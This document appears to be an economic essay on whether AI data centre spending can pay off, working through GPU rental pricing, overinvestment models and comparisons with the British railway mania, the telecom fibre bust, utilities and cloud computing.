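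Meta could measure this benefit with an experiment. It would keep a random group of users on an older, cheaper system, give everyone else the new one, and compare the advertising income from each group. The benefit per GPU-hour is then

value per GPU-hour = extra yearly income ÷ extra GPU-hours per year

Suppose the new system raises a company's $200 billion of annual advertising revenue by 4%, or $8 billion, and needs 200,000 more GPUs. Those GPUs run for a total of 1.75 billion hours a year, so each GPU-hour adds $4.57 of revenue, well above the campus's break-even rent of $2.80.

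However, part of an investment can be poor even when the average looks good. If the first 100,000 GPUs brought in $7 billion in a year and the second 100,000 only $1 billion, an hour on a GPU in the second group would be worth $1.14. The company should have stopped earlier, but it would learn this only by testing systems of several sizes.

One company's gain can also come at a rival's expense. If half of the $8 billion came from advertisers who moved their budgets from a rival, the benefit to the industry would be $2.29 per GPU-hour, less than the cost. Revenue can also hide a benefit. When a search company adds AI answers to stop users from leaving, its revenue may stay flat even though the investment paid off. To measure the benefit, the company would have to compare its revenue with what it would have earned without the AI, using a test that runs long enough for some users without AI answers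 to leave.

Outsiders can't run these experiments. Companies could help outsiders by publishing how many GPU-hours go to advertising, search, research and outside customers, and by charging their own divisions the market rent for GPUs. If a division still wanted the GPUs at that price, that would be some evidence that they were worth it.

Advertising can also bring in money from people who use AI for free. OpenAI introduced advertisements in February 2026 and said in August that they were on course to earn $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That is about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of September.

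### What companies must believe

Wachter and Wachter approach the question from the other side, with their estimate that the spending makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. They start with 2022, when the five companies spent $155 billion. If a quarter of their capital wore out each year and this spending just replaced it, they owned $620 billion of capital. In the model, a productivity rise by a factor *x* makes companies want *x* times as much capital. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, they have to replace what wears out of the old stock in the first year, expand the stock, and then replace what wears out of the larger stock for three years:

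total spending = *K*₀ × (*δ* + (*x* − 1) + 3 × *δ* × *x*)

Here *K*₀ is $620 billion, *δ* is 0.25 and total spending is $2,452 billion, which gives *x* = 2.69. The required return cancels out because Wachter and Wachter assume it is the same before and after the rise. The next table changes their assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Implied productivity factor |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.7 |
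| Capital lasts six years instead of four | 2.3 |
| Required return falls from 15% to 10% | 2.2 |
| A quarter of the spending is a mistake | 2.1 |
| Half of the 2022 spending was not for AI and continues unchanged | 4.4 |

The factor stays above 2 in every case, so the companies expect a very large improvement. But Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers could be caught up in a bubble. Managers could also be too cautious, in which case the true factor would be higher.

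Sales are still far below that expectation. In the model, the AI sector's yearly output rises from $870 billion before the boom to about $2.3 trillion by the end of 2027. This sector is broader than AI because it includes all of the five companies' capital spending, even on warehouses. Still, the increase of nearly $1.5 trillion is about 14 times the current yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Advertising, cloud services and other products would have to supply most of the difference.

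Competition weakens the premise further, because each company may be acting sensibly while the industry builds too much. Wachter and Wachter test this by treating each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied factor is then 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They take this as a sign that expectations are high even for individual companies. But the same technology can hardly be three times as productive for Oracle as for Amazon. Oracle started from a small base and is probably betting on taking business from its rivals, and the companies can't all gain market share.

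The spending is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the cloud companies didn't all form their expectations independently. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use 7 gigawatts of its chips. To that extent, Amazon's investment reflects the two developers' forecasts of what their customers will pay.

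## Why can a useful technology be a poor investment?

A technology can be worth far more to its users than it costs and still lose money for the companies that supply it, because competition can push prices below what users would be willing to pay. Once an owner has bought GPUs, selling computing time at any price above running cost is better than leaving them idle, so too much capacity can push prices below full cost. A race for a few dominant positions can lead companies to build too much capacity. In 2026 a shortage protected GPU owners from such prices, but it may end while their chips are still usable.

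### From benefit to price

Suppose AI can do a task that would otherwise cost a company $100 in staff time. A supplier without rivals could charge close to $100. If several suppliers do the task equally well, they can undercut one another to win customers, and the price falls towards their costs. A supplier with a better model can charge more, but only by as much as the improvement is worth to the customer. If its answers save the customer $5 of checking, it can charge up to $5 more than its rivals.

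Suppose the price of the task settles at $2.00. Supplying it costs $2.50, of which 40 cents covers running costs and $2.10 recovers the price of the hardware and building with a fair return.

| | Per task |
|---|---|
| Benefit to the user | $100.00 |
| Price | $2.00 |
| Benefit the user keeps | $98.00 |
| Supplier's full cost | $2.50 |
| Supplier's loss | $0.50 |
| Net gain to society | $97.50 |

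Economists call the $98 that the user keeps consumer surplus. The supplier's captured value, the part of the benefit it keeps as profit, is negative. At a price of $3.00, the supplier would make a 50-cent profit and the user would still keep $97. A price increase equal to 1% of the user's benefit would therefore turn a bad investment into a good one.

Most real benefits are smaller than in this example. The *Annual Economic Report 2026* (June 2026) from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reviewed the evidence. It found that studies of individual tasks often show time savings of 20% to 50%, but most estimates of economy-wide productivity gains are below 1% a year. In a $30 trillion economy, about the size of America's, a gain of 0.5% a year would be worth roughly $760 billion a year after five years. That is barely more than the $730 billion a year that users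 may have to pay by 2028 to support the data centres built from 2025 to 2027. The comparison is rough, because AI companies also sell abroad and many of the estimates date from 2024 or 2025, before AI agents were in wide use. Still, the total benefit could limit prices too, especially if businesses adopt AI slowly.

### Pricing after the chips are bought

A sunk cost is one that an owner can't get back whatever it does next. The supplier in the example should buy GPUs only if it expects a price of at least $2.50 a task. Once it has bought them, it gains from selling idle capacity at any price above 40 cents a task. Similarly, the 200-megawatt campus needs about $2.80 per GPU-hour to break even but costs only 39 cents per GPU-hour to run, so its owner would still rent out GPUs at 86% below the break-even rent. The owner could also sell the chips, but in a glut their resale price would fall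 too.

Suppose two owners each have enough GPUs for 100 million of these tasks a year. Each needs $210 million a year after running costs to recover its capital with a fair return. Customers choose on price alone and can get the task done elsewhere for $2.50, so neither owner can charge more than that. Demand turns out to be 160 million tasks.

If both owners charge $2.50, each sells 80 million tasks and earns $168 million after running costs. If one cuts its price to $2.40, it fills all its GPUs and earns $200 million, while its rival sells only 60 million tasks and earns $126 million. The rival can then earn $190 million by cutting its price to $2.30, which gives the first owner a reason to cut again. The cuts continue until the price reaches $1.66. Below that, an owner earns more by going back to $2.50 and selling only the 60 million tasks that its rival lacks the capacity to run.

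If each owner changes its price unpredictably, each earns on average only what those leftover tasks would bring in at $2.50. The next table shows the result at different levels of demand.

| Demand (million tasks a year) | Lowest price | Average price | Each owner's yearly income after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $210 million |
| 180 | $2.08 | $2.27 | $168 million |
| 160 | $1.66 | $1.98 | $126 million |
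| 120 | $0.82 | $1.10 | $42 million |
| 100 | $0.40 | $0.40 | Nothing |

When demand is 20% below capacity, the owners lose 40% of their income. The user's $100 benefit plays no part in the calculation.

Real owners have some protection against falling prices. Long contracts fix many prices, and two owners might realise that a price war hurts both and stop cutting prices. That restraint would be hard to maintain among the 90 companies that served models through OpenRouter in late 2025. The example fits GPU rental and the hosting of open-weight models better than it fits the leading developers, who compete mainly on quality.

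### How much innovators usually keep

Innovators usually keep little of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated their share at about 2.2% for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001.

Nordhaus treated an innovation as something that lowers the cost of production. If innovators kept most of the saving, prices would fall by less than costs, and profits would rise as productivity grew. He used data on productivity and profits to estimate how much they kept. At first an innovator captured about 7% of the saving, and competition then eroded that profit by about 20% a year. A simple calculation shows how these figures lead to such a small share. If the saving to society lasts forever and the discount rate is 9%, the innovator's share of the total value is

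7% × 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20) = 2.2%

The estimate is an average over the whole economy, and a company with a strong patent may keep far more. The measured share is also lower because some of the productivity growth came from sources no company could have charged for, such as public research. The result depends heavily on the 20% rate of erosion, which Nordhaus had to judge from limited evidence.

Nordhaus counted only profit above the normal return on capital, so a low share doesn't mean that investors lost money. If AI produced $5 trillion of benefits a year, 2.2% would be $110 billion a year on top of a normal return. His estimate also concerns innovators, while data centre owners mostly rent out equipment that others invented and that rivals can also buy. The estimate is a reason to doubt that a very useful technology will earn large profits, but it doesn't show whether a particular data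 centre will recover its cost.

### Why companies might build too much

Companies that expected prices to stay below full cost would have no reason to add capacity. They may add it anyway if they think only a few of them will end up with most of the market.

Take five companies that compete for $1 trillion of future profit, before the cost of their investment. Each expects a share of the profit equal to its share of the total investment. In the standard model of such a contest, with *n* companies and a prize *V*, each company's best choice is to invest

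*x* = *V* × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*²

The five companies invest $160 billion each, or $800 billion in total, which is four fifths of the $1 trillion prize. Each expects to receive $200 billion, for a profit of $40 billion. If all five halved their investment, each would still receive $200 billion and its profit would rise to $120 billion. But if only one company halved its investment, it would receive $111 billion and its profit would fall to $31 billion. If the prize turns out to be only $500 billion after they have invested the full $800 billion, they lose $300 billion between them.

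In this example, investment determines only who gets the profit. Real data centres also do useful work, so only part of the spending on them could be excessive. In a BIS working paper, *The AI investment race*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) estimates the size of that part using a model based on company accounts and disclosed deals. In a baseline he calls conservative, companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, so a third of their investment is excessive. If that share applied to the roughly $800 billion that the five largest American spenders plan to spend in 2026, the excess would be about $265 billion.

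The estimate rises to about three times the efficient level if demand is less elastic. This is probably because customers then buy little more when prices fall, so new capacity creates less new business and takes more from rivals. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how customers respond to token prices and GPU rents, which nobody knows. The other crucial assumption is that a few companies will take most of the market. If many companies share it instead, a head start is worth less and they have less reason to race.

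The BIS annual report includes scenarios from the same research in which the sector's total surplus (revenue minus capital spending and debt service) shrinks as the companies spend more. The surplus can become negative if AI's productivity is half what they expected and they lose some of their financing. The scenarios cover total spending of about $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. JPMorgan and Gartner now expect $5.5 trillion to $7.5 trillion, though they may be counting more companies.

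Debt makes a bust worse because it can force owners to sell. Suppose a company has $10 billion of GPUs and owes $6 billion, and its lenders won't let the debt exceed 60% of the equipment's value. If GPU prices fall 30%, the equipment is worth $7 billion and supports only $4.2 billion of debt. If the company can raise money only by selling GPUs, it has to sell $4.5 billion of them, nearly two thirds of what it owns, to repay enough debt to meet the limit. A company without debt could keep them all running.

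Few buyers can use such specialised equipment, so forced sales lower prices further and push other owners over their limits. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, these losses grow with debt, and larger booms end in deeper busts. Companies that rush to commit money early, through debt or by investing in their own customers, also make a bust more likely. Long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements are paying for a rising share of AI infrastructure, according to *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026).

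### Why another study finds too little investment

Zhang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the race to develop better models. When a developer improves its model, some of its extra profit comes from rivals, which is no gain to society. But users also receive benefits that they don't pay for. The developer invests more than is best for society if the profit it takes from rivals is greater than these unpaid benefits.

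They compare the two with a formula based on market shares:

profit taken from rivals ÷ unpaid benefit to users = (1 − *s*₀ − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the developer's own share and *s*₀ is the share of free and cheap alternatives, treated as open-weight models sold at cost. When a user switches from one of these to the improved model, the user gains and no rival loses profit. With *s* = 0.27 and *s*₀ = 0.19, the ratio is 0.74.

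If a small improvement earns the developer $1.50, about 74 cents of that comes from rivals' profits, and users gain another $1.00 that they don't pay for. Society gains $1.76, 17% more than the developer, so developers stop improving their models slightly too early. With other estimates of how customers respond to prices, the ratio ranges from 0.15 to 0.89, so the conclusion holds but the size of the gap is uncertain.

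| | Rungcharoenkitkul | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What companies invest in | The AI build-out | Better models |
| How rivals behave | They race to commit money first | They don't change their plans |
| Debt and busts | Included | Not included |
| Data | Company accounts and disclosed deals | Prices and sales on OpenRouter |
| Result | About 50% too much investment | Slightly too little investment |

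Different assumptions about rivals explain only part of the disagreement. Even when Zhang and colleagues model developers that respond to one another's releases, they find that society would benefit from more frequent releases, though this model has a stable solution only for some release costs. The larger difference is that they look at the benefit of a slightly better model, while Rungcharoenkitkul includes the losses when companies build for revenue they never earn.

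Companies could therefore build too many data centres and still do too little to improve their models. But the two kinds of investment overlap. Four fifths of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to research, so a developer that did more research would need more GPUs.

Even if Zhang and colleagues are right, investors may still do poorly. In their model, developers invest too little because users get benefits without paying for them, and those benefits are worth nothing to shareholders.

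### What could let suppliers keep more

Scarcity of chips and power has protected GPU owners best so far, and it doesn't have to last for a chip's whole life for them to recover their costs. If the campus sold every hour, it could recover its full cost, including the building and a 10% return, in two years at $6.80 an hour or in three years at $4.85. B300s rented for nearly $11 an hour in late November, and IREN's recent three-year contracts pay more than $4.50. Owners with such contracts could recover nearly all their costs before a glut affects them.

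Companies that build later have less protection because their suppliers also raise prices. The head of Singapore's central bank, Chia Der Jiun, said that the AI race had created competition for scarce chips and energy and was raising the unit cost of computing, TechNode Global reported. If chips become plentiful before power does, owners of sites with a power connection can keep more of the profit that now goes to chip makers. Shortages can also make a later glut worse. The BIS warns that companies sign long contracts to secure future capacity, which leaves them more exposed if demand is lower than expected.

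Demand could also exceed supply for years. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than computing capacity over the past year, which supports this view. The fall in B300 rents in November is evidence against it, although SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply. Over a longer period, AI could reduce the demand for its own products. In one BIS scenario, automation moves income from workers to the owners of capital, who spend less of it on goods and services. Companies then see little reason to automate further, and growth eventually falls below its historical rate. This would matter less for a chip that has to pay for itself by 2031 than for a building that should last 20 years.

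Frontier developers can charge well above the cost of serving their customers because there are only a few of them. In the last quarter of market share data from Zhang and colleagues, only three developers each had more than 5% of OpenRouter's paid revenue. The median gross margin they observed was 73%. But a leading model faced a new rival of similar or better quality more than once every two weeks, so developers have to spend much of that margin on the next model. Data centre owners benefit from these high prices only if developers need GPUs badly enough to bid up rents.

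After a bust, a new company could probably use cheap second-hand GPUs for several years, though it would still need a model that customers want. Customers still pay about $3 an hour for an H100, a chip launched four years ago, and at least $1 for the older A100. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) argues that a bust might not make it easier for new companies to enter, because AI chips, unlike the long-lived telecom assets sold after the crash of 2001, become obsolete too soon for newcomers to benefit from buying them cheaply. The prices customers still pay for older chips make this argument less convincing.

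Switching costs could let developers keep customers even when rivals offer something better. Kshirsagar and Chen think lasting switching costs are the most likely outcome and compare them with the advantages that keep Google dominant in search. But on OpenRouter, customers switch quickly. Zhang and colleagues find that when the available models change, half of customers' response comes within about five and a half weeks. A typical frontier model becomes one of an application's ten most-used models a week after it appears on OpenRouter. The largest users have the most to gain from switching, because even a small saving per token soon pays for testing a new model.

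But these data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. If those companies provide most of the industry's revenue, switching costs could still protect its profits.

Bundling AI with existing products can also help a supplier keep customers. Suppose a software company makes $20 a month from each customer before the cost of AI. It adds an AI assistant that costs $2 a month per customer, including capital, and doesn't raise its price. The assistant costs $200 a month for every 100 customers, so to break even it has to keep ten who would otherwise have left. If every rival adds a similar assistant, customers have less reason to switch, and all the companies may end up with higher costs and the same number of customers. Few companies publish figures that would show whether their assistants are keeping customers or only adding costs.

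These advantages would help different companies. A developer that keeps its customers can use its profits to develop new models or negotiate lower rents, while a company that owns only GPUs depends on them staying scarce and on the contracts it signed during the shortage.

### What losses would say about AI

AI can be useful even if its suppliers make heavy losses. In the first example, the supplier loses 50 cents on every task while the user gains $98. The BIS notes that past investment manias, including those in canals and railways, began with real technological breakthroughs that attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify.

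Losses alone can't show that a technology was useful, either, because a useless one would lose money too. An analyst can measure the benefit directly, for example by comparing the work of people with and without access to AI. Customers' response to a price rise also provides evidence. If the price of the $2.00 task rises to $2.50 and customers keep buying it with their own money, it is worth at least its full cost to them, and the earlier losses came from selling it too cheaply. If most of them stop, the task was worth less to them than it cost to supply.

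## What happened to investors in earlier infrastructure booms?

Many investors in earlier infrastructure booms lost heavily, although the railways and cables stayed in use for decades. Demand grew quickly, but companies had built for far more demand than there was. AI data centres are less risky in one way, since customers are using most of the capacity that exists today. But their investors can't wait as long for demand to catch up, because most of the money goes on chips, which soon become obsolete.

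### Britain's railway mania

In the 1840s, British investors put more money into railways, relative to the size of their economy, than Americans are now putting into AI. A railway company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament approved each year shows how enthusiasm for railways rose and fell. The figures below come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), a history of the railway mania by a mathematician at the University of Minnesota.

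| Year | Miles of railway approved |
|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 |
| 1844 | 805 |
| 1845 | 2,700 |
| 1846 | 4,538 |
| 1847 | 1,354 |
| 1850 | 8 |

Railways took several years to build, so spending peaked after the excitement had faded. It reached about £44 million in 1847, when the British government's whole budget was about £50 million. Odlyzko compares that year's investment to more than $1 trillion in the United States in 2010, about 7% of the country's output. Almost all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters.

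Railway investors hoped for dividends of about 10% a year because some established lines had paid that much. Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway. They had first sold for £50, paid 10% for some years and risen to a peak of £120. At the end of 1849 they stood at £20, down 83% from the peak, and she doubted that the company would pay any dividend for that half-year. Charles Darwin's shares in a stronger company, the London and North Western, had fallen about 55% from their peak.

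By the end of 1850, Britain's railways as a whole had raised about £240 million and were taking in about £13 million a year. Running costs took roughly half of that income, leaving lenders and shareholders an annual return of less than 3% on the capital. If running costs still took the same share, a 10% return would have required income of about £48 million a year, more than three and a half times the actual figure. Some lines had only just opened, so returns could still improve, but not to 10%.

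Railway passenger journeys roughly doubled between 1845 and 1850, but the length of open line grew more than two and a half times, so there were fewer journeys per mile.

### Why investors misjudged demand

The success of Britain's railway mania of the 1830s, which was about half as large as the one in the 1840s, misled later investors. Share prices crashed in 1837, but the lines opened, filled with traffic and made money. Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) presents it as a rare case of a giant, wildly speculative boom that was profitable for investors. People who had sold in the crash looked foolish a few years later, so investors in the 1840s had some reason to ignore warnings.

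Forecasting methods also stopped working. Railway companies hired "traffic takers" to count the people and goods already moving along a route and estimate what a railway would carry. Their estimates were remarkably accurate in the 1830s, but by the 1840s many lines were competing for the same traffic, which the method didn't account for. Suppose the traffic between two towns is worth £60,000 a year. If three companies each plan a line and each counts all of that traffic, they promise their investors a total of £180,000 a year.

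Investors could have caught the mistake by adding up the forecasts. Odlyzko argues that they could have seen from reliable figures available at the time that demand would be too low to produce the expected profits, but they ignored those figures for years, until the lines opened. He thinks the explanation lies only partly in fraud and creative accounting, for which the railway promoter George Hudson became notorious. The mania had many powerful critics, but the most influential had misread the 1830s too, and he thinks their unconvincing warnings may even have encouraged more investment.

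Some economic historians don't accept that investors were deluded. In statistical studies, railway share prices followed dividends, growth and risk throughout the mania, which is evidence against a bubble. The two views can be reconciled, because a share price can be sensible given this year's dividend and still be far too high if new lines are about to take the company's traffic.

Railway investment in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845, although shareholders had lost their enthusiasm. They had already spent so much that finishing the lines for a small return was better than abandoning them. For example, if a line costs £1 million and its owners have spent £600,000 when they learn that it will earn only £30,000 a year, the return is 3% on the whole cost but 7.5% on the £400,000 still to be spent. The owners therefore finish the line and add to the glut.

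The *Economist* wrote in 1855 that the railways were an honour to the age but "commercially, they are great failures". In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) asked Odlyzko and the bubble historians William Quinn and John Turner about the popular view that the losses were worth it because Britain got its railways, and found them less positive. The booms left behind an inefficient network, as contemporaries and later observers have noted. But Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced a worse one, because few people then understood how railways would affect the economy.

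### American telecoms and fibre

American telecom companies repeated several of these mistakes in the late 1990s. They spent an average of 1.10% of GDP a year from 1996 to 2003, or roughly $860 billion in total. New long-haul fibre-optic networks, the best-remembered part of the boom, cost about $100 billion, according to Odlyzko. The rest included spending on local lines, switches and mobile networks.

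The companies justified the long-haul networks with a forecast that was badly wrong. Executives at WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest internet networks, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In May 2000, UUNET's Mike O'Dell predicted that it would grow at least a million-fold in five years. But in 1998 Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko, then researchers at AT&T, had estimated that traffic doubled every three or four months only in 1995 and 1996, and had since gone back to doubling about once a year. The difference compounds quickly:

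- Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by 2^(365 ÷ 100) = 12.6 in a year and by about 310,000 in five years.
- Doubling every year multiplies it by 2⁵ = 32 in five years.

A company that planned for the first rate and got the second would have had nearly 10,000 times the capacity it needed. No company built that much, but the forecast made almost any new cable look necessary.

Better equipment added to the surplus. Optical fibres carry data as pulses of light, and engineers learned to send many colours of light through one fibre at once. Moving from one colour at 2.5 gigabits a second to 80 colours at 10 gigabits each multiplies a fibre's capacity by 320 without any digging. This reduced the number of fibres owners needed just as they finished laying new ones.

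Owners left most of the fibre dark, never connecting it to the equipment that sends light through it. In the newsletter *Financed Like Utilities*, vedanjanam puts the share in use at close to 3%. That figure exaggerates the waste, because digging a trench costs far more than the fibre, so a sensible company lays plenty of spare fibre while the trench is open. If the trench costs $90,000 a mile and a cable with 100 fibres costs $10,000, laying only three fibres would save less than a tenth of the total. Companies wasted more by digging several trenches along the same routes.

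Prices fell sharply as these networks competed. Internet transit is the service of carrying a customer's data to the rest of the internet. According to William Norton, a co-founder of the data centre company Equinix, its American price fell from about $1,200 a month per megabit per second in 1998 to $120 in 2003, a fall of 37% a year. If traffic doubled each year over the same period, total spending on transit still rose about threefold (32 × 0.1 = 3.2). The network owners had borrowed on the expectation that their market would grow thousands of times faster than it did.

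Global Crossing, which had built an international fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $22 billion of assets in its accounts. A Singaporean company later paid $250 million for just over 60% of the reorganised business. WorldCom filed in July 2002, after admitting to accounting fraud, and its bankruptcy was the largest in American history at the time. vedanjanam puts investors' losses in the telecom bust at about $2 trillion. That is more than twice what the companies had spent on construction, so most of the losses must have come from falls in share prices.

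Later owners could make money from networks that had ruined their first owners, because the later owners paid much less for them. Level 3, another fibre company, bought several of its failed or struggling rivals, including Global Crossing in 2011. Google was buying dark (unused) fibre by the mid-2000s, shortly before online video made traffic grow sharply. The cables had lost little of their usefulness, and a new owner could fit them with the latest lasers to get a far faster network than the builder had planned.

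### Where investors did better

Electric utilities gave investors steadier returns because regulators set their prices to cover their costs. A utility usually had a monopoly in its area. In return, the regulator limited what it could charge, using a formula that is still common:

allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + allowed return × capital not yet recovered

Like a regulated utility, an AI data centre has to cover its running costs, depreciation and a return on investment to break even. The regulator adjusts the utility's price until revenue covers all three, while a GPU owner has to accept the market price. Suppose a power plant costs $1 billion, lasts 40 years and costs $50 million a year to run, and the regulator allows an 8% return. In its first year, the utility may collect $155 million, made up of $50 million for running costs, $25 million for depreciation and an $80 million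 return. If customers then use 20% less electricity and costs stay the same, the regulator can let the price rise by 25% to keep revenue unchanged, whereas a GPU owner that loses a fifth of its customers usually has to cut its price.

Electric utilities offered investors safety but not large profits. Factories gained enormously from electric motors, but they paid by the kilowatt-hour, whatever they made with the power. Utilities therefore couldn't share in their customers' gains, as Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* points out. Regulation also didn't protect people who bought shares in the heavily indebted holding companies that controlled many utilities. Samuel Insull's, one of the biggest, collapsed in 1932.

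A long contract gives a data centre owner some of the same protection. But a utility could spread its costs over every home and factory in a city, whereas a data centre often has a single customer. The contract therefore protects the owner only to the extent that this customer can pay.

The cloud-computing build-out of the 2010s is a closer match, because it also depended on short-lived equipment. Amazon's cloud division wrote off its servers over only three years, but in 2019 it made an operating profit of $9.2 billion on revenue of $35.0 billion, a margin of 26%. So a short life doesn't rule out a good return. Amazon could add servers in small steps as paying customers arrived, and it sold them storage, databases and other software along with the computing. It also had few rivals of similar size.

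The five largest American spenders invested about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, according to Wachter and Wachter, and plan to invest about five times as much in 2026. Like the railway companies, they are now building for customers they expect to have in several years.

Heavy investment in a new technology can pay off, as it did with cloud computing and the railways of the 1830s. Wang and Chen cite research by Greenwood and colleagues, who found that a steep rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lower average returns.

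### How large is the AI boom by comparison?

Van Nieuwerburgh compares booms by dividing average annual investment by GDP. In the table's first column of percentages, the figures for electrification and highways are from his March draft, and the other three are from the September version. The last column multiplies each average by the number of years.

| American boom | Period | Average share of GDP per year | Total, as a share of one year's GDP |
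|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1870–1890 | 2.24% | 47% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% | 23% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% | 29% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 1.10% | 9% |
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.63% | 29% |

The AI boom is the largest by yearly spending. Its total would be about three times that of the telecom boom and would match that of Britain's railway mania, which Odlyzko compares to spending about $4 trillion, or 28% of a year's output, in the American economy of 2010. But British investors spent most of their total in about five years, so their spending was more intense.

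The AI figure is a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending on data centres, power infrastructure and computing equipment, most of which has yet to happen. In Van Nieuwerburgh's central scenario, developers never complete about 43% of the capacity they have planned. The historical figures are also less comparable than the table suggests. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) describes an interview in which he said he had assembled them on different bases and that the railroad figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure includes chips, the nearest equivalent to that equipment.

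His revisions show how much the definitions matter. Between March and September, the telecom figure rose from 0.8% to 1.10% and the AI figure from 2.8% to 3.63%. The railroad figure fell from 2.4% to 2.24%, and the period it covers now starts five years later.

The ranking changes when the booms are compared by their peak year of spending. Tunguz puts the peak at 6.0% of GDP for American railroads and 1.2% for telecoms, while Wachter and Wachter put the telecom peak at about 1.5%. Wachter and Wachter also estimate that the five largest AI spenders reached 1.2% in 2025 and will reach 2.4% in 2026, which would put AI above telecoms but well below the railroads' best year. These estimates overstate the share spent in the United States because they compare the companies' worldwide spending with American GDP.

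### Chips can't wait for demand

Railway track and fibre could lie underused for years and still be valuable when traffic arrived, but GPUs can't. The next table shows how much value an owner keeps if the expected income starts late while the equipment ages. The calculation uses a 10% return and a constant income that would have just recovered the cost if it had started on time.

| Asset | Useful life | Income starts 3 years late | Income starts 5 years late |
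|---|---|---|---|
| Railway track or fibre | 40 years | 75% | 61% |
| Data centre building and power connection | 20 years | 71% | 55% |
| GPUs and other IT equipment | 5 years | 34% | Nothing |
| The 200-megawatt campus as a whole | | 46% | 18% |

The owner of a fibre cable loses about two fifths of its value in a five-year wait, while the owner of the campus loses more than four fifths. If rents fell, the campus owner would lose even more, because the first years are worth the most.

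Much of the telecom money also went on switches and other electronics that aged quickly, so the contrast with AI is a little overstated. An AI bust would leave behind buildings and power connections, which outlast the chips and account for about a third of the campus's cost. If the same share applies to Van Nieuwerburgh's projection, spending on these long-lived assets would be nearly 1.2% of GDP a year, slightly more than everything spent in the telecom boom.

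Later users might not get full value from those assets. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that changes in power density, cooling and networking can make a data centre expensive to refit for new chips. The power connection is probably the most likely to keep its value, since almost any future data centre would need one. Someone who bought a failed site cheaply would still have to buy new GPUs, which are most of the cost, whereas the buyer of a failed fibre network mainly had to add lasers and switches.

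An AI developer spends about a third of the money on the site before buying the chips. If demand weakens before it has committed to that purchase, it can leave the building empty and save the other two thirds. A half-built railway, by contrast, was worth little until someone finished it. AI investment could therefore stop much faster than railway investment did after 1847, which would limit the glut but sharply reduce chip makers' sales.

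### Busy GPUs and dark fibre

Customers are using the installed GPUs, whereas most of the fibre was never lit. Four-year-old H100s still rent for about $3 an hour. Alibaba had assigned nearly all of its 155,000 GPUs to jobs, though many used little of the chips' capacity.

This difference in unused capacity matters less for predicting losses than it seems, because AI data centres would get into financial trouble with a much smaller share of their capacity idle than the fibre networks had. A telecom company could leave 97% of its fibres dark at little extra cost, but leaving 30% of GPU hours unsold raises the campus's break-even rent from $2.60 to $3.70.

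Investors' money also supports some of today's high use. Many telecom customers were internet start-ups that spent their investors' money and stopped ordering when the funding stopped. OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so its investors are paying part of the cost of the GPUs it uses.

The evidence on demand is much better than it was in 2000. The growth rate that WorldCom's executives quoted was by then years out of date, whereas the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew more than fivefold in a year. Investors can also read Anthropic's published accounts. But they can't yet tell whether revenue will keep growing long enough to fill the data centres due to open in 2027 and 2028.

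The cloud companies' forecasts are a closer parallel to the railway companies' double counting. The cloud companies can't all gain market share, and Oracle in particular seems to be counting on customers its rivals also expect to win. As with the railways, the test is to add up all the forecasts and compare the total with what customers could plausibly spend.

Technical progress also threatens the owners of AI data centres, as it did the owners of fibre networks. New lasers multiplied the capacity of existing fibre, and better software multiplies the tokens each existing GPU can produce. In both cases the owner has more to sell, but so does every competitor. Demand for AI has kept up so far. Internet traffic also kept growing after 2000, but too slowly for companies with large debts.

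The largest AI companies began with far stronger finances than the fibre builders. They funded the early years of the boom from profits on advertising, software and cloud services, and could survive a bad investment that would have bankrupted Global Crossing. But that protection is shrinking. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five largest spenders' combined capital spending will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, and *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes a shift from cash flow to debt across the sector. Railway shareholders of the 1840s mostly lost their own savings, but as AI companies borrow more, more of any loss could fall on lenders, as it did in telecoms.

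## Who loses if the income falls short?

If a data centre doesn't earn back its cost, its contracts determine who bears the loss. Meta would bear most of it at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. At the neocloud CoreWeave, shareholders would lose money first, then lenders. Some chip suppliers have also promised to cover other companies' losses, and they might have to pay just as their own sales were falling.

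Suppose the $8.2 billion campus earns income worth only $6.2 billion after operating costs. The project loses $2 billion under any contract. The table shows who bears the loss.

| How the owner paid | Owner's shareholders lose | Lenders lose | Tenant loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money only | $2.0 billion | | |
| 70% debt | $2.0 billion of the $2.5 billion they put in | Nothing | Nothing |
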